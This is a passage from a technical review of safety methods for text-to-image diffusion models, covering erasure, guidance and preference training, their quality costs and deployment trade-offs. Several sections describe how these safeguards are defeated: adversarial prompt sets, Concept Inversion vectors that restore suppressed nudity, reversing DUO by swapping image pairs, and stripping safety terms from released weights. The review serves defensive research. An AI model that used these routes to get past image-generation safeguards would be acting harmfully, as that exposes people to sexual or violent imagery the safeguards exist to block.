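A high LPIPS is also ambiguous. The altered model may draw a different bottle of ketchup that is just as good. Some of the original model's pictures of women may have shown nudity, and changing those was intended. Having a classifier or a person check whether each picture still shows what the prompt asked for would separate these cases from damage, but Park and colleagues report only the LPIPS distances and some sample images.

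Removing nudity changed pictures of women much more than pictures of men, except with ESD, which changed both equally. At DUO's stronger setting, the value for women rises to 0.55, almost as high as ESD's, while the value for men stays at 0.20. DUO's training images came from the one-word prompt "naked", which may have produced mostly women. For UCE, the difference could come from the text vectors, since a word loses more when its vector overlaps more with the vector for "nudity", as "swimsuit" did in the two-number example.

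Guidance is missing from this test. In principle a negative prompt should harm related concepts, because it weakens every trait they share with the forbidden one, such as bare shoulders. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025) does include SLD. It reports a "target proportion", apparently the share of images that still show the forbidden content, and a score called pinpoint-ness, which seems to measure how much nearby content survives. These are its results for sexual, violent and similar material:

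| Method | Target proportion | Pinpoint-ness |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.647 | 0.589 |
| SLD | 0.340 | 0.527 |
| UCE | 0.604 | 0.550 |
| Receler (an erasure method) | 0.271 | 0.306 |
| ESD | 0.344 | 0.127 |

SLD and ESD suppressed almost the same amount, so they are easy to compare. SLD kept about nine tenths of the original model's pinpoint-ness and ESD about a fifth. UCE kept slightly more than SLD but removed hardly anything. Each value is an average over five runs with different random seeds, and the runs differed by far less than SLD and ESD did. If pinpoint-ness measures how well a method spares related content, as its name suggests, SLD guidance at moderate strength damages that content much less than ESD does.

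### Image quality in general

For nudity, Park and colleagues report that DUO's CLIPScore on ordinary COCO captions is 30.84 at $\beta = 250$ and 19.88 at $\beta = 500$. The 19.88 is almost certainly a misprint, because 500 is the milder setting and changed the pictures of women and men less than 250 did. A score near 20 would mean that the images had largely stopped matching their captions, much as ESD-u's did after it erased 723 concepts.

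Park and colleagues also applied DUO to Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer. The FID improved as they altered the model more, falling from 21.83 for the original to 21.26 at $\beta = 500$ and 20.49 at $\beta = 250$. If safety training makes the images more like real photographs, the FID improves, whatever else the model has lost. A good FID does rule out a general collapse, which is the first thing to check.

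AlignGuard shows more clearly how quality falls as a method gets stronger. Liu and colleagues trained it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at four LoRA ranks. The rank limits how much training can change the weights.

| LoRA rank | CLIPScore on COCO | FID on COCO | IP on CoProV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 33.52 | 69.77 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 32.87 | 68.68 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 32.32 | 70.96 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 31.91 | 73.42 | 0.03 |
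| 16 | 30.99 | 77.67 | 0.03 |

Raising the rank from 2 to 16 lowers the IP from 0.08 to 0.03, but it also raises the FID by 9 points and lowers the CLIPScore by almost 2. Rank 2 already achieves most of the suppression, with an FID slightly better than the original model's. Going from rank 8 to 16 only does damage, since the IP stays the same. It is also unclear whether an IP of 0.03 is safer than 0.07, since both are close to the detectors' false-alarm rate. A developer could reasonably choose rank 2, although Liu and colleagues settled on rank 4 as a good balance.

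How AlignGuard compares with its competitors on quality also depends on the rank. At rank 4, it had a better FID and CLIPScore than SLD, ESD-u and UCE in the main comparison. At rank 8, its FID of 73.42 would have been the worst of the four, and its CLIPScore would have been below those of SLD and UCE. But at ranks 2 and 4, it was both safer and less damaging than all three on this test.

Small differences in CLIPScore deserve little weight here. Using 50 prompts instead of 100 in AlignGuard's merging step raised its CLIPScore from 32.32 to 33.34, nearly the original model's score, while IP rose only from 0.07 to 0.08. The number of prompts should be a minor detail, yet changing it moved the CLIPScore by more than the gap between AlignGuard and SLD, which scored 32.24.

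Merging can also break the model. When Liu and colleagues combined the seven LoRAs with Task Vectors, which adds the weight changes together, the FID rose to 179.60 and the CLIPScore fell to 4.80. The broken model's IP was still 0.25, a less safe score than that of a working model merged with AlignGuard's own procedure.

The damage may be greater on larger models. FID rose by 1.2 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1.5 on version 2.1, but by 6.3 on SDXL. SDXL's images also became slightly less varied. The average LPIPS between pairs of its images fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while on version 1.5 it stayed at 0.71. CLIPScore fell by about one point on all three models.

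### Counts, colours and other details of the prompt

Neither FID nor CLIPScore is built to detect an error like a grey beak in an otherwise good image of a bird when the prompt asked for a yellow one. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* argues that these two measures have made recent safety methods look almost free of side effects. Its evaluation used one generated image for each of TIFA's 4,081 harmless prompts. A vision-language model answered 25,829 questions about the images, roughly six per prompt. About two thirds were yes-or-no questions, and the rest were multiple choice.

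The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and methods trained or configured to remove nudity. The table gives TIFA scores as percentages of correct answers, overall and for two question categories. The last column is the average success rate on four sets of adversarial prompts and I2P's sexual prompts. STEREO is an erasure method hardened against attacks, and Safe-CLIP retrains the text encoder on pairs of safe and unsafe content.

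| Method | TIFA | Food | Counting | CLIPScore | FID | Unsafe prompts that succeed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 76.3 | 84.1 | 63.6 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6 |
| RECE | 74.8 | 80.2 | 61.1 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1 |
| SLD Medium | 73.9 | 82.3 | 63.0 | 25.5 | 21.85 | 59.8 |
| DES | 71.6 | 71.1 | 59.3 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0 |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 79.4 | 61.9 | 24.6 | 21.69 | 2.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 68.7 | 44.5 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4 |
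| MACE | 62.6 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 7.4 |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 58.1 | 56.6 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1 |

The paper's main example is DES, which blocks 99% of the unsafe prompts and has a better FID than the unprotected model, but scores 4.7 points lower on TIFA overall and 13 points lower on food questions. (The paper reports these losses as 6.2% and 13.0%, but the first is relative to the original score and the second is in points. The relative loss on food questions is 15.5%.) AdvUnlearn blocks even more unsafe prompts but loses 13.2 points overall, and its accuracy on counting falls from 63.6% to 44.5%.

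The criticism that these metrics miss damage to harmless content applies more to FID than to CLIPScore. DES has a better FID than the unprotected model, and AdvUnlearn has a better FID than SLD, though AdvUnlearn lost more than five times as many TIFA points as SLD. The protected models rank in the same order by CLIPScore as by TIFA, except that SLD and DES tie on CLIPScore. But CLIPScore doesn't show how large the damage is or where it occurs. A fall from 26.5 to 25.5 looks trivial unless the reader knows how narrow the usual range is. When the researchers calculated DES's CLIPScore separately for each category of TIFA prompt, it stayed close to 0.30 (equivalent to 30 on the scale above), even for food.

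Two further tests support the finding. On GenEval, which checks simple arrangements of objects, DES scored 56.7 and AdvUnlearn 54.2, compared with 60.8 for the original model. The researchers left out GenEval's tasks on position and attribute binding because the original model fails most of them. The losses were larger on 100 prompts averaging 66 words. GPT-4o graded these images, and the original model scored 56.1, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. A long prompt contains more details to get wrong, so people who write detailed prompts probably notice the damage most.

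### Why a retrained text encoder loses details

DES and AdvUnlearn both change the text encoder, and the paper looks for the cause in the vectors it produces for harmless prompts. One effect is that the vectors crowd together. With $z_i$ for the vector of prompt $i$, scaled to length one, and $\bar z$ for the average over $B$ prompts, the spread is

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert z_i - \bar z \rVert^2$$

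Dividing the altered encoder's spread by the original's gives a ratio, and a ratio below 1 means contraction.

Contraction can happen even though DES has a loss term to protect harmless prompts. That term compares each prompt's new vector with its own old one and doesn't measure the distances between prompts. Suppose two harmless prompts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training moves them to (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96). Each still has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with its old position, so the penalty is only 0.04. But the spread has fallen by more than half, from 0.50 to 0.23. If the prompts were "two dogs" and "three dogs", the denoising network would have a much smaller difference to distinguish them by.

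Safety training also changes which prompts lie close together. For each prompt, the researchers found its five nearest neighbours before and after training, then divided the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct prompts across the two lists. If four of the five remain, the result is 4/6, or 0.67, and if three remain, it is 3/7, or 0.43. They call the combination of contraction and reshuffled neighbours semantic collapse.

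DES has a higher spread ratio (0.80) than AdvUnlearn (about 0.72), and the two rank in the same order on TIFA. Within DES, food has the lowest spread ratio, 0.68, and the largest loss. Across TIFA's categories, the loss correlates with the spread ratio at −0.86 and with the overlap of neighbours at −0.90.

These correlations cover only about a dozen categories, and some results don't fit the pattern. The overlap of neighbours is almost the same for DES (0.52) and AdvUnlearn (0.50), though their TIFA scores are 8.5 points apart. More importantly, MACE and STEREO lose more detail than DES, even though they edit the denoising network and leave the text encoder's vectors unchanged. Food is also MACE's worst category, with a loss of 29 points, so food may be fragile whatever happens in the encoder. Semantic collapse is therefore at best one of several ways to lose detail.

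### Keeping the text vectors apart

The paper's repair, Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization (SAGE), keeps DES's training procedure and adds two loss terms. The first penalises contraction:

$$L_{\text{spread}} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{new}})$$

The penalty is zero if the spread is at least as large as before. A version that also penalized expansion suppressed less unsafe content and had a lower CLIPScore, perhaps because it left the encoder less room to move harmless prompts away from unsafe ones.

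The second term preserves the neighbourhood of each harmless prompt. The program pairs each harmless prompt in a training batch with the 15 prompts most similar to it according to the original encoder. It then compares the similarities of these pairs under the original encoder with those under the encoder being trained. The loss is 1 minus the correlation between the old and new similarities, so it is lowest when the pairs that were closest remain the closest.

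Restoring the old neighbourhoods can also bring back nudity, because some harmless prompts are already associated with it in the original encoder. SAGE therefore adds the vector for "nudity" to each new vector before measuring the similarities. In a smaller test, omitting this step raised the average success rate of unsafe prompts from 1.1% to 4.3% and the rate for Ring-A-Bell from 2.8% to 14.0%.

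| Training | TIFA | CLIPScore | Unsafe prompts that succeed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 1.0 |
| With the spread term | 74.5 | 26.2 | 1.1 |
| With the neighbourhood term | 76.0 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| With both (SAGE) | 75.4 | 26.4 | 1.2 |

This experiment is better evidence for the diagnosis than the correlations, because it changed the geometry and the details came back. SAGE recovers 3.8 of the 4.7 points that DES lost, and most of the loss on food. The neighbourhood term alone recovers even more, but unsafe prompts then succeed slightly more often. However, both terms also hold the encoder closer to its original state, so another restraint with the same overall strength might have helped as well.

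The safety figure may be somewhat optimistic. In tests with seven different numbers of neighbours, the average success rate varied between 1.1% and 4.1% with no trend. It was 3.8% with 5 neighbours, 1.1% with 15 and 3.3% with 20. The researchers chose 15, the best value, after testing on prompts from the same collections they used for the final results, so a developer who trained SAGE on another model might not achieve 1.2%.

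SAGE also preserves harmless content less well when it is trained to suppress more kinds of harm. To cover violence, hate and other harms on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers added 8,931 training pairs. The resulting version had a CLIPScore of 24.9, compared with 26.3 for the version trained only on sexual content and 26.5 for the original model. Its CLIPScore lead over DES shrank from 0.9 to 0.2. The researchers report no TIFA scores for this broader version, so readers can't tell from the paper how many details it loses.

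### AlignGuard and guidance on the same questions

Most of the methods in the TIFA study are forms of erasure, but its appendix includes a comparison with AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The first five rows are TIFA scores, and the last is the average success rate of unsafe prompts for sexual content.

| | No protection | AlignGuard | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 79.1 | 75.9 | 75.7 |
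| Food | 85.8 | 83.5 | 79.3 |
| Colour | 82.2 | 80.8 | 77.6 |
| Counting | 69.7 | 70.8 | 67.8 |
| Activities | 72.3 | 66.9 | 68.5 |
| Unsafe prompts that succeed (%) | – | 36.5 | 12.2 |

Preference training also loses details. AlignGuard loses 3.2 points overall, although Liu and colleagues had reported only small changes in its FID and CLIPScore. The pattern of losses differs from that of the retrained encoders. Scores fall most on questions about what people are doing, fall little on food and colours, and don't fall at all on counting. AlignGuard's training pairs may be the reason, because many unsafe prompts describe actions such as fighting or bullying, and the safe images replace those actions with others. Contracted text vectors can't be the reason, because AlignGuard trains the denoising network.

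On this newer model, SAGE suppresses more unsafe content than AlignGuard and damages about as much harmless content. But the comparison covers only sexual content, the one category this version of SAGE was trained to remove, while AlignGuard was trained on seven. SAGE also did worse than on version 1.4, losing 3.4 points instead of 0.9 and scoring 6.5 points below the original on food. Its success against semantic collapse on version 1.4's encoder hasn't fully carried over to the newer model's encoder.

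The evidence on guidance covers only moderate strengths. SLD Medium lost 2.4 TIFA points, less than most of the erasure methods, but it only reduced the success rate of unsafe prompts from 67.6% to 59.8%. RECE did better on both measures in this test, losing 1.5 points and lowering the rate to 18.1%. On GenEval, SLD's accuracy on pictures of two objects fell from 34.9% to 25.8%, while its accuracy on counting rose slightly. Losing one of two requested objects is a milder form of the failure Kil and colleagues saw with SLD Max, which dropped the subject of the prompt altogether.

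*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* gives no TIFA scores for SLD's Strong and Max settings, the ones with suppression comparable to that of erasure and preference training. It also includes no tests of negative prompts. The closest substitute is Chen and colleagues' test on COCO captions, in which a negative prompt fell between SLD Medium and SLD Strong on suppression, FID and CLIPScore. A negative prompt probably loses about as many details as SLD does at similar strength, but this is a guess, because FID and CLIPScore can't show whether an image has the right number of objects.

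## What each approach costs to deploy, update and combine

Guidance needs no preparation but slows the generation of every image. Erasure and preference training take work before release but don't affect generation speed. Which approach uses fewer resources overall depends on how many images people generate, how often the list of forbidden concepts changes and who holds the weights.

### Preparation and running time

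*SAFREE* (2024) timed six methods on a single A6000 graphics card, with 100 sampling steps per image and nudity as the concept to remove. Concept Ablation and RECE are erasure methods.

| Method | Preparation (seconds) | Time per image (seconds) | Weights changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | about 4,500 | 6.78 | 94.65 |
| Concept Ablation | about 484 | 5.94 | 2.23 |
| RECE | about 3 | 6.80 | 2.23 |
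| UCE | about 1 | 6.78 | 2.23 |
| SLD Max | 0 | 9.82 | 0 |
| SAFREE | 0 | 9.85 | 0 |

SLD Max took about 45% longer per image than the models altered with ESD and UCE because its safety term requires an extra noise prediction at each step. Ordinary guidance makes two predictions per step, or 200 per image here, while SLD makes three, or 300. The additional 100 predictions took about 3 seconds. Total time rose slightly less than the 50% increase in predictions, probably because SLD doesn't lengthen other work, such as decoding the final latent. A negative prompt adds no time because it replaces the empty prompt used in ordinary guidance.

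These timings are approximate. Generating images took 12% less time with Concept Ablation than with UCE, although neither method adds anything to the network. Preparation times vary even more. Zhang and colleagues measured 11.2 minutes for ESD, compared with the other figure of 4,500 seconds (75 minutes).

SAFREE was as slow as SLD, probably because it processes the image features with both the original prompt and the cleaned one. Other sampling-time methods range from much faster to much slower. *AEGIS* (2026) reports 3.99 seconds per image on an RTX 4090 with 50 steps, which was faster than SLD and SAFREE and slightly slower than unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method needs a small component trained on 120 samples per concept, which takes a few seconds. Kil and colleagues' spatial guidance takes more than five times as long as ordinary sampling.

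Preference training needs the most preparation. Liu and colleagues trained each of AlignGuard's LoRAs on one graphics card in about 2 hours for Stable Diffusion and about 18 hours for SDXL, so seven categories take about 14 or 126 hours. The developer also has to generate the training images. AlignGuard's 15,690 pairs contain 31,380 images, which would take about 59 hours at 6.78 seconds each. Fewer sampling steps and larger batches would shorten this considerably, but generating the pairs could still take longer than training on them. Park and colleagues generated only 256 pairs for nudity, which would take about an hour at the same speed.

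As a rough estimate, if SLD adds 3 seconds to every image, ESD's 75 minutes of training save computing time overall only after about 1,500 images. For AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion, that takes about 17,000 images counting only the training, or about 87,000 with the slow estimate for generating pairs included. A busy hosted service could reach these numbers within days, but someone who makes a few hundred pictures at home never would. UCE saves time from the first image, so speed alone gives no reason to choose SLD over it.

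### Adding a forbidden concept

With guidance, the operator adds a word to the list. SLD turns the list into a single noise prediction, so a longer list doesn't slow it down. But the list has to fit within the text encoder's 77-token limit, and each new term changes the direction all the terms share. Adding "weapons" could therefore slightly weaken the push away from nudity.

To erase another concept with UCE, the developer adds it to the list and solves for the matrices again, which takes seconds. Starting from the original matrices with the complete list is safer, because editing the already edited matrices can disturb the concepts erased earlier. ESD needs another training run, and settings that worked for one concept may not work for several.

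AlignGuard takes the most work. The developer generates captions and image pairs for the new concept, retrains the LoRA for that category and repeats the merge. This takes a little over 2 hours on Stable Diffusion if the developer has kept the seven separate LoRAs. A concept that fits none of the categories would need an eighth LoRA. Testing the existing model first makes sense because AlignGuard also suppressed most unsafe images for 200 concepts outside its training data.

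AlignGuard generates its training images with the model being aligned, so a developer who switches to a new image generator needs new images and seven new LoRAs, but can reuse the prompts. The developer can also reuse an SLD list unchanged if the new model supports the same kind of guidance.

With any of these methods, developers should repeat the tests on harmless prompts after each change. If every new concept also requires thousands of test images, editing is only a small part of the work.

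### Hosted services and released weights

Users of a hosted generator can't access the sampling code, so guidance stays on for as long as the operator wants. The operator can also send a correction to everyone at once. If the developer releases the weights, users can delete the safety term from the code or leave out a LoRA that comes as a separate file. Updates are also harder to enforce, because people can keep using an old copy.

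Liu and colleagues recommend merging AlignGuard's LoRA into the model before release. Someone who has neither the original weights nor the LoRA can't separate the two and would have to retrain the model to undo the change.

This protection works only if the original weights have never been public. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are public, so anyone who wants an unprotected copy can download one. For models like this, a merged change mainly protects people who use the safer copy and don't want to see unsafe images.

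Park and colleagues also advise applying DUO before the weights are released, and warn that attackers could manipulate the unlearning process to produce more harmful content. For example, an attacker could swap the two images in every pair, so that training favours the unsafe one. DUO needed about 64 pairs to suppress nudity, so reversing it might not take many more. The retraining needed to undo DUO may therefore take a few hours on one graphics card, far less than training a generator from scratch.

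New EU rules ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). In practice, providers with users in the EU have until then to decide how their generators handle sexual content.

### Models that need only a few steps

Distillation makes an image generator much faster by training a copy of it to finish an image in two to eight steps instead of 50 to 100. In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (ICLR 2026), Patel, Fang and colleagues report that distilled models inherit unsafe content from the original and can produce more of it. They also explain why the usual safety methods work poorly with these models.

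Patel and colleagues ran their distilled models with classifier-free guidance switched off, which leaves negative prompts with no effect. The network makes only the prompted prediction, so there is no empty-prompt prediction for a negative prompt to replace. This corresponds to a guidance scale of $s = 1$, where the push away from a negative prompt, which has strength $s - 1$, is zero.

An operator could still compute SLD's safety term, but the network would then make three predictions per step instead of one, which would cancel much of the gain in speed.

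Sampling-time methods can also start too late to affect a model that generates an image in four steps. SLD's Strong preset starts guidance after 7 steps, and Concept Corrector first checks the image after 10. Of SLD's four presets, only Max would have any effect on a four-step model without new settings.

Diffusion-DPO has a different difficulty. Its loss uses errors in the noise prediction as a substitute for errors in the image. In an ordinary diffusion model, the two are proportional. If $f(x_t)$ is the clean image that the model predicts from the noisy image $x_t$, then

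$$\lVert x_0 - f(x_t)\rVert^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2$$

Some distilled models calculate their output by mixing this clean-image estimate with the noisy image. Even a perfect noise prediction then doesn't give exactly the right image, so a loss on the noise prediction doesn't accurately measure the error in the image. This mismatch can't fully explain the poor results, because Patel and colleagues also tried a loss based directly on errors in the predicted image, and it still removed unsafe content poorly.

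They argue that both losses ignore consistency, the property that makes few-step generation possible. A consistent model predicts the same final image from a very noisy version of a picture as from a slightly less noisy one. Their method, Consistency-enforced Preference-driven Unlearning (CePU), puts this property into the preference loss:

1. The program takes a safe image and its unsafe counterpart, which it has made with SDEdit as in DUO.
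2. It adds two neighbouring amounts of the same noise to each image.
3. The model predicts the clean image from both noisy versions, and the program measures the squared difference between the two predictions.
4. The frozen reference model does the same, and the program subtracts its difference from the trained model's.
5. The DPO loss uses the results in place of the noise errors. Training makes the predictions more consistent for the safe image and less consistent for the unsafe one.

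A second loss term keeps the model's predictions for safe images close to the reference model's.

The new measure is only a partial substitute for the error in the image. Suppose the correct value of one number is 1.0, and the model predicts 0.7 from a very noisy version and 0.9 from a less noisy one. The total error of 0.3 is the sum of two steps, 0.2 and 0.1. The square of the total is 0.09, but the squares of the steps add up to only 0.05. The missing 0.04 is twice the product of the two steps. CePU leaves such products out because they would require comparing every pair of steps. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a heuristic and may not rank images in the same order as the full formula.

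### CePU against the other approaches

Patel and colleagues compared preference training, erasure and SAFREE on distilled models, using four sampling steps for each. All the preference methods learned from the same set of image pairs. The next table shows how much each method reduced the number of exposed body parts NudeNet detected over I2P and five sets of adversarial prompts, and the LPIPS distance from the unaltered model's images on harmless prompts. DreamShaper-V8-LCM and SD-Turbo are distilled models based on Stable Diffusion. FADE is an erasure method designed to spare neighbouring concepts.

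| Method | DreamShaper: reduction (%) | DreamShaper: LPIPS | SD-Turbo: reduction (%) | SD-Turbo: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 3.0 | 0.34 | 49.5 | 0.06 |
| UCE | 70.4 | 0.19 | 39.2 | 0.08 |
| ESD-u | 79.2 | 0.27 | 96.2 | 0.48 |
| FADE | 98.2 | 0.41 | 83.2 | 0.11 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 91.7 | 0.08 | 93.2 | 0.16 |
| DUO | 90.4 | 0.05 | 88.8 | 0.08 |
| AlignGuard | 93.0 | 0.10 | 98.2 | 0.14 |
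| CePU | 95.8 | 0.08 | 99.3 | 0.08 |

On DreamShaper, all four preference methods in the table suppressed more nudity than UCE and ESD-u and changed harmless images less. FADE suppressed the most nudity but changed harmless images much more. SAFREE had little effect, which fits the expectation that guidance works poorly on few-step models, although the test did not include SLD or negative prompts.

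Patel and colleagues' criticism of the ordinary DPO loss is too strong for nudity, since plain Diffusion-DPO removed more than 90% of nudity detections on both models. The loss's weakness is clearer in their celebrity test. When they removed Angelina Jolie from DreamShaper-V8-LCM, both Diffusion-DPO and CePU eliminated all recognisable images of her. But a celebrity detector recognised other famous people in only 9% of Diffusion-DPO's images, compared with 33% of AlignGuard's, 55% of CePU's and 68% of the unaltered model's. On these models, the ordinary loss seems to fail mainly by damaging related content.

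Some of CePU's lead may come from tuning. Patel and colleagues chose the weight of its second loss term after trying several values on I2P prompts, which also count towards the nudity results. Its lead over AlignGuard on SD-Turbo is also small in absolute terms. CePU leaves 6 detections and AlignGuard leaves 16, down from an original 876.

CePU makes it practical to change a distilled model directly. Training takes about 15 minutes on one A5000 card. The alternative is to remove unsafe content from the original model and then distil that model again. Patel and colleagues cite 32 hours on one A100 card for one distillation method and 36 hours on 72 A100s, or about 2,600 card-hours, for another. In their tests, this slower approach suppressed unsafe content about as well as changing the distilled model directly.

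### Whether guidance works on an altered model

Park and colleagues suggest that developers can combine unlearning with data filtering, guidance during sampling and checks on finished images. Using two approaches should be safer than using one if each misses different prompts. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning together with guidance in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* and found that adding guidance often helped little.

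They applied SLD Medium and SAFREE to Stable Diffusion 1.4 models trained with DUO at four strengths (a lower $\beta$ is stronger). The nudity test used 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts and the violence test 150 I2P prompts. The table gives defence success rates in percent. The last two columns show results for Shin and colleagues' remedy, which replaces the usual negative words with a learned vector.

| Concept and $\beta$ | DUO alone | With SLD | With SAFREE | With SLD and learned vector | With SAFREE and learned vector |
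|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, 250 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Nudity, 500 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 84.2 | 97.9 | 96.8 |
| Nudity, 1,000 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 99.0 | 95.8 |
| Nudity, 2,000 | 44.2 | 48.4 | 56.8 | 93.7 | 94.7 |
| Violence, 250 | 60.7 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 74.0 |
| Violence, 500 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 93.3 |
| Violence, 1,000 | 61.3 | 76.0 | 79.3 | 88.0 | 94.7 |
| Violence, 2,000 | 18.7 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 76.0 | 83.3 |

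For nudity, ordinary guidance sometimes helped a little and sometimes made things worse. At $\beta = 500$, the setting that Park and colleagues recommend against attackers who can only submit prompts, SLD stopped one more prompt out of 95, while SAFREE let through eight more. The paper's title is too sweeping for violence, because SLD and SAFREE each roughly tripled the defence success rate, from 18.7% to almost 60%, when DUO had been applied lightly.

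According to Shin and colleagues, the results are poor because an unlearned model no longer draws nudity when given the word "nudity", so SLD's safety term no longer points towards nudity. An adversarial prompt may still elicit nudity in another way, because the model retains some knowledge of it.

With ESD, the effect could be worse, because its training reverses the direction. In the earlier example, one number in the latent is 0.20 with the empty prompt, and ESD lowers the prediction for "nudity" from 0.30 to 0.10. Suppose an adversarial prompt still produces 0.30. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the guided value is 0.95. If the operator adds the negative prompt "nudity", it becomes

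$$0.10 + 7.5\,(0.30 - 0.10) = 1.60$$

The negative prompt would then push the image towards nudity. This follows from ESD's training target, but Shin and colleagues tested only DUO, so how often it happens is unknown.

SLD's failure on DUO's models may have nothing to do with unlearning, because *Detect-and-Guide* found that SLD Medium does almost nothing against Ring-A-Bell prompts even on an unaltered model. The SAFREE results are better evidence of an effect from unlearning. Only 11.4% of Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded against SAFREE in its developers' own test on an unaltered model, while 43.2% succeeded against SAFREE combined with the most lightly trained DUO model. The comparison is uncertain, because the two tests had different set-ups and Ahn and Jung measured a much higher success rate against SAFREE alone. Running both kinds of guidance on the original model with the same 95 prompts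 would settle the question.

### A learned vector in place of words

The remedy uses Concept Inversion, an attack that Park and colleagues had used against DUO. It searches for a text vector that makes the altered model reproduce unsafe images. Shin and colleagues collected 77 nude images and 150 violent ones from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each concept, they kept the DUO model's weights fixed and adjusted a single vector until the model predicted the noise in those images as well as possible. SLD or SAFREE then steered generation away from this vector instead of from a list of words. The search took about 15 minutes per model.

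When SLD used the learned vector, its defence success rate for nudity rose to between 93.7% and 100% at every DUO strength. This supports the explanation that the models still contain the concept but ordinary words no longer activate it.

The vector also changed the images more. Shin and colleagues measured similarity to the original model's images as 1 minus LPIPS. For nudity at $\beta = 500$, it fell from 0.70 with DUO alone to 0.56 after adding SLD with the vector. A stronger setting of DUO also improves safety but changes the images more, so a fair comparison has to be made at similar levels of change. The combination is still slightly better for nudity on that basis. At $\beta = 2{,}000$, SLD with the vector stopped 93.7% of prompts at a similarity of 0.71, compared with 92.6% at 0.70 for DUO alone at $\beta = 500$.

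Combining the two approaches clearly helped with violence, but not always because of the learned vector. DUO alone at $\beta = 500$ reached 75.3% with a similarity of 0.63. DUO at $\beta = 1{,}000$ with ordinary SLD reached 76.0% with a similarity of 0.78, and DUO at $\beta = 2{,}000$ with SLD using the learned vector gave almost exactly the same result. An operator who wants this level of protection could therefore use ordinary words instead of the vector and avoid collecting violent images. The vector is useful for reaching higher rates.

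Developers may not need to search for a new vector when they update the model. A nudity vector from the model with $\beta = 500$ also worked on the other three, where SLD's rate was between 90.5% and 100%. But a vector that works across models is dangerous to publish. Shin and colleagues found that the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated a harmful image when they used the vector as a prompt. A hosted service can keep the vector secret, but a developer who releases it with the model weights gives users a way to request unsafe content.

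### Layers that don't rely on the same words

The advice to layer defences is sounder for filters outside the model, because filters on prompts and finished images don't depend on how the altered model responds to the word "nudity". Liu and colleagues recommend that hosted services combine AlignGuard with a tool such as Latent Guard, which checks prompts against a blacklist by comparing their text vectors. Park and colleagues recommend data filtering and safety checkers.

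Such layers can still share weaknesses. Suppose an altered model produces unsafe images for 7% of adversarial prompts, and a classifier misses 20% of unsafe images. If the failures are unrelated, only 1.4% of prompts produce an unsafe image that the classifier misses. But DUO uses NudeNet to select its training pairs, so nude images that NudeNet doesn't recognise never enter the training data, and the model may continue to produce them. If the operator also uses NudeNet as the final filter, the filter will tend to miss the same images, and the combined rate could be much closer to 7%. A different detector would be a better final filter.

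Prompt filters similarly depend on the text encoder, which DES and TEA retrain. A filter such as Latent Guard relies on the encoder's vectors to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones, and TEA deliberately makes the two hard to distinguish. The operator would have to keep the original encoder for the filter and use the retrained one only to generate images.
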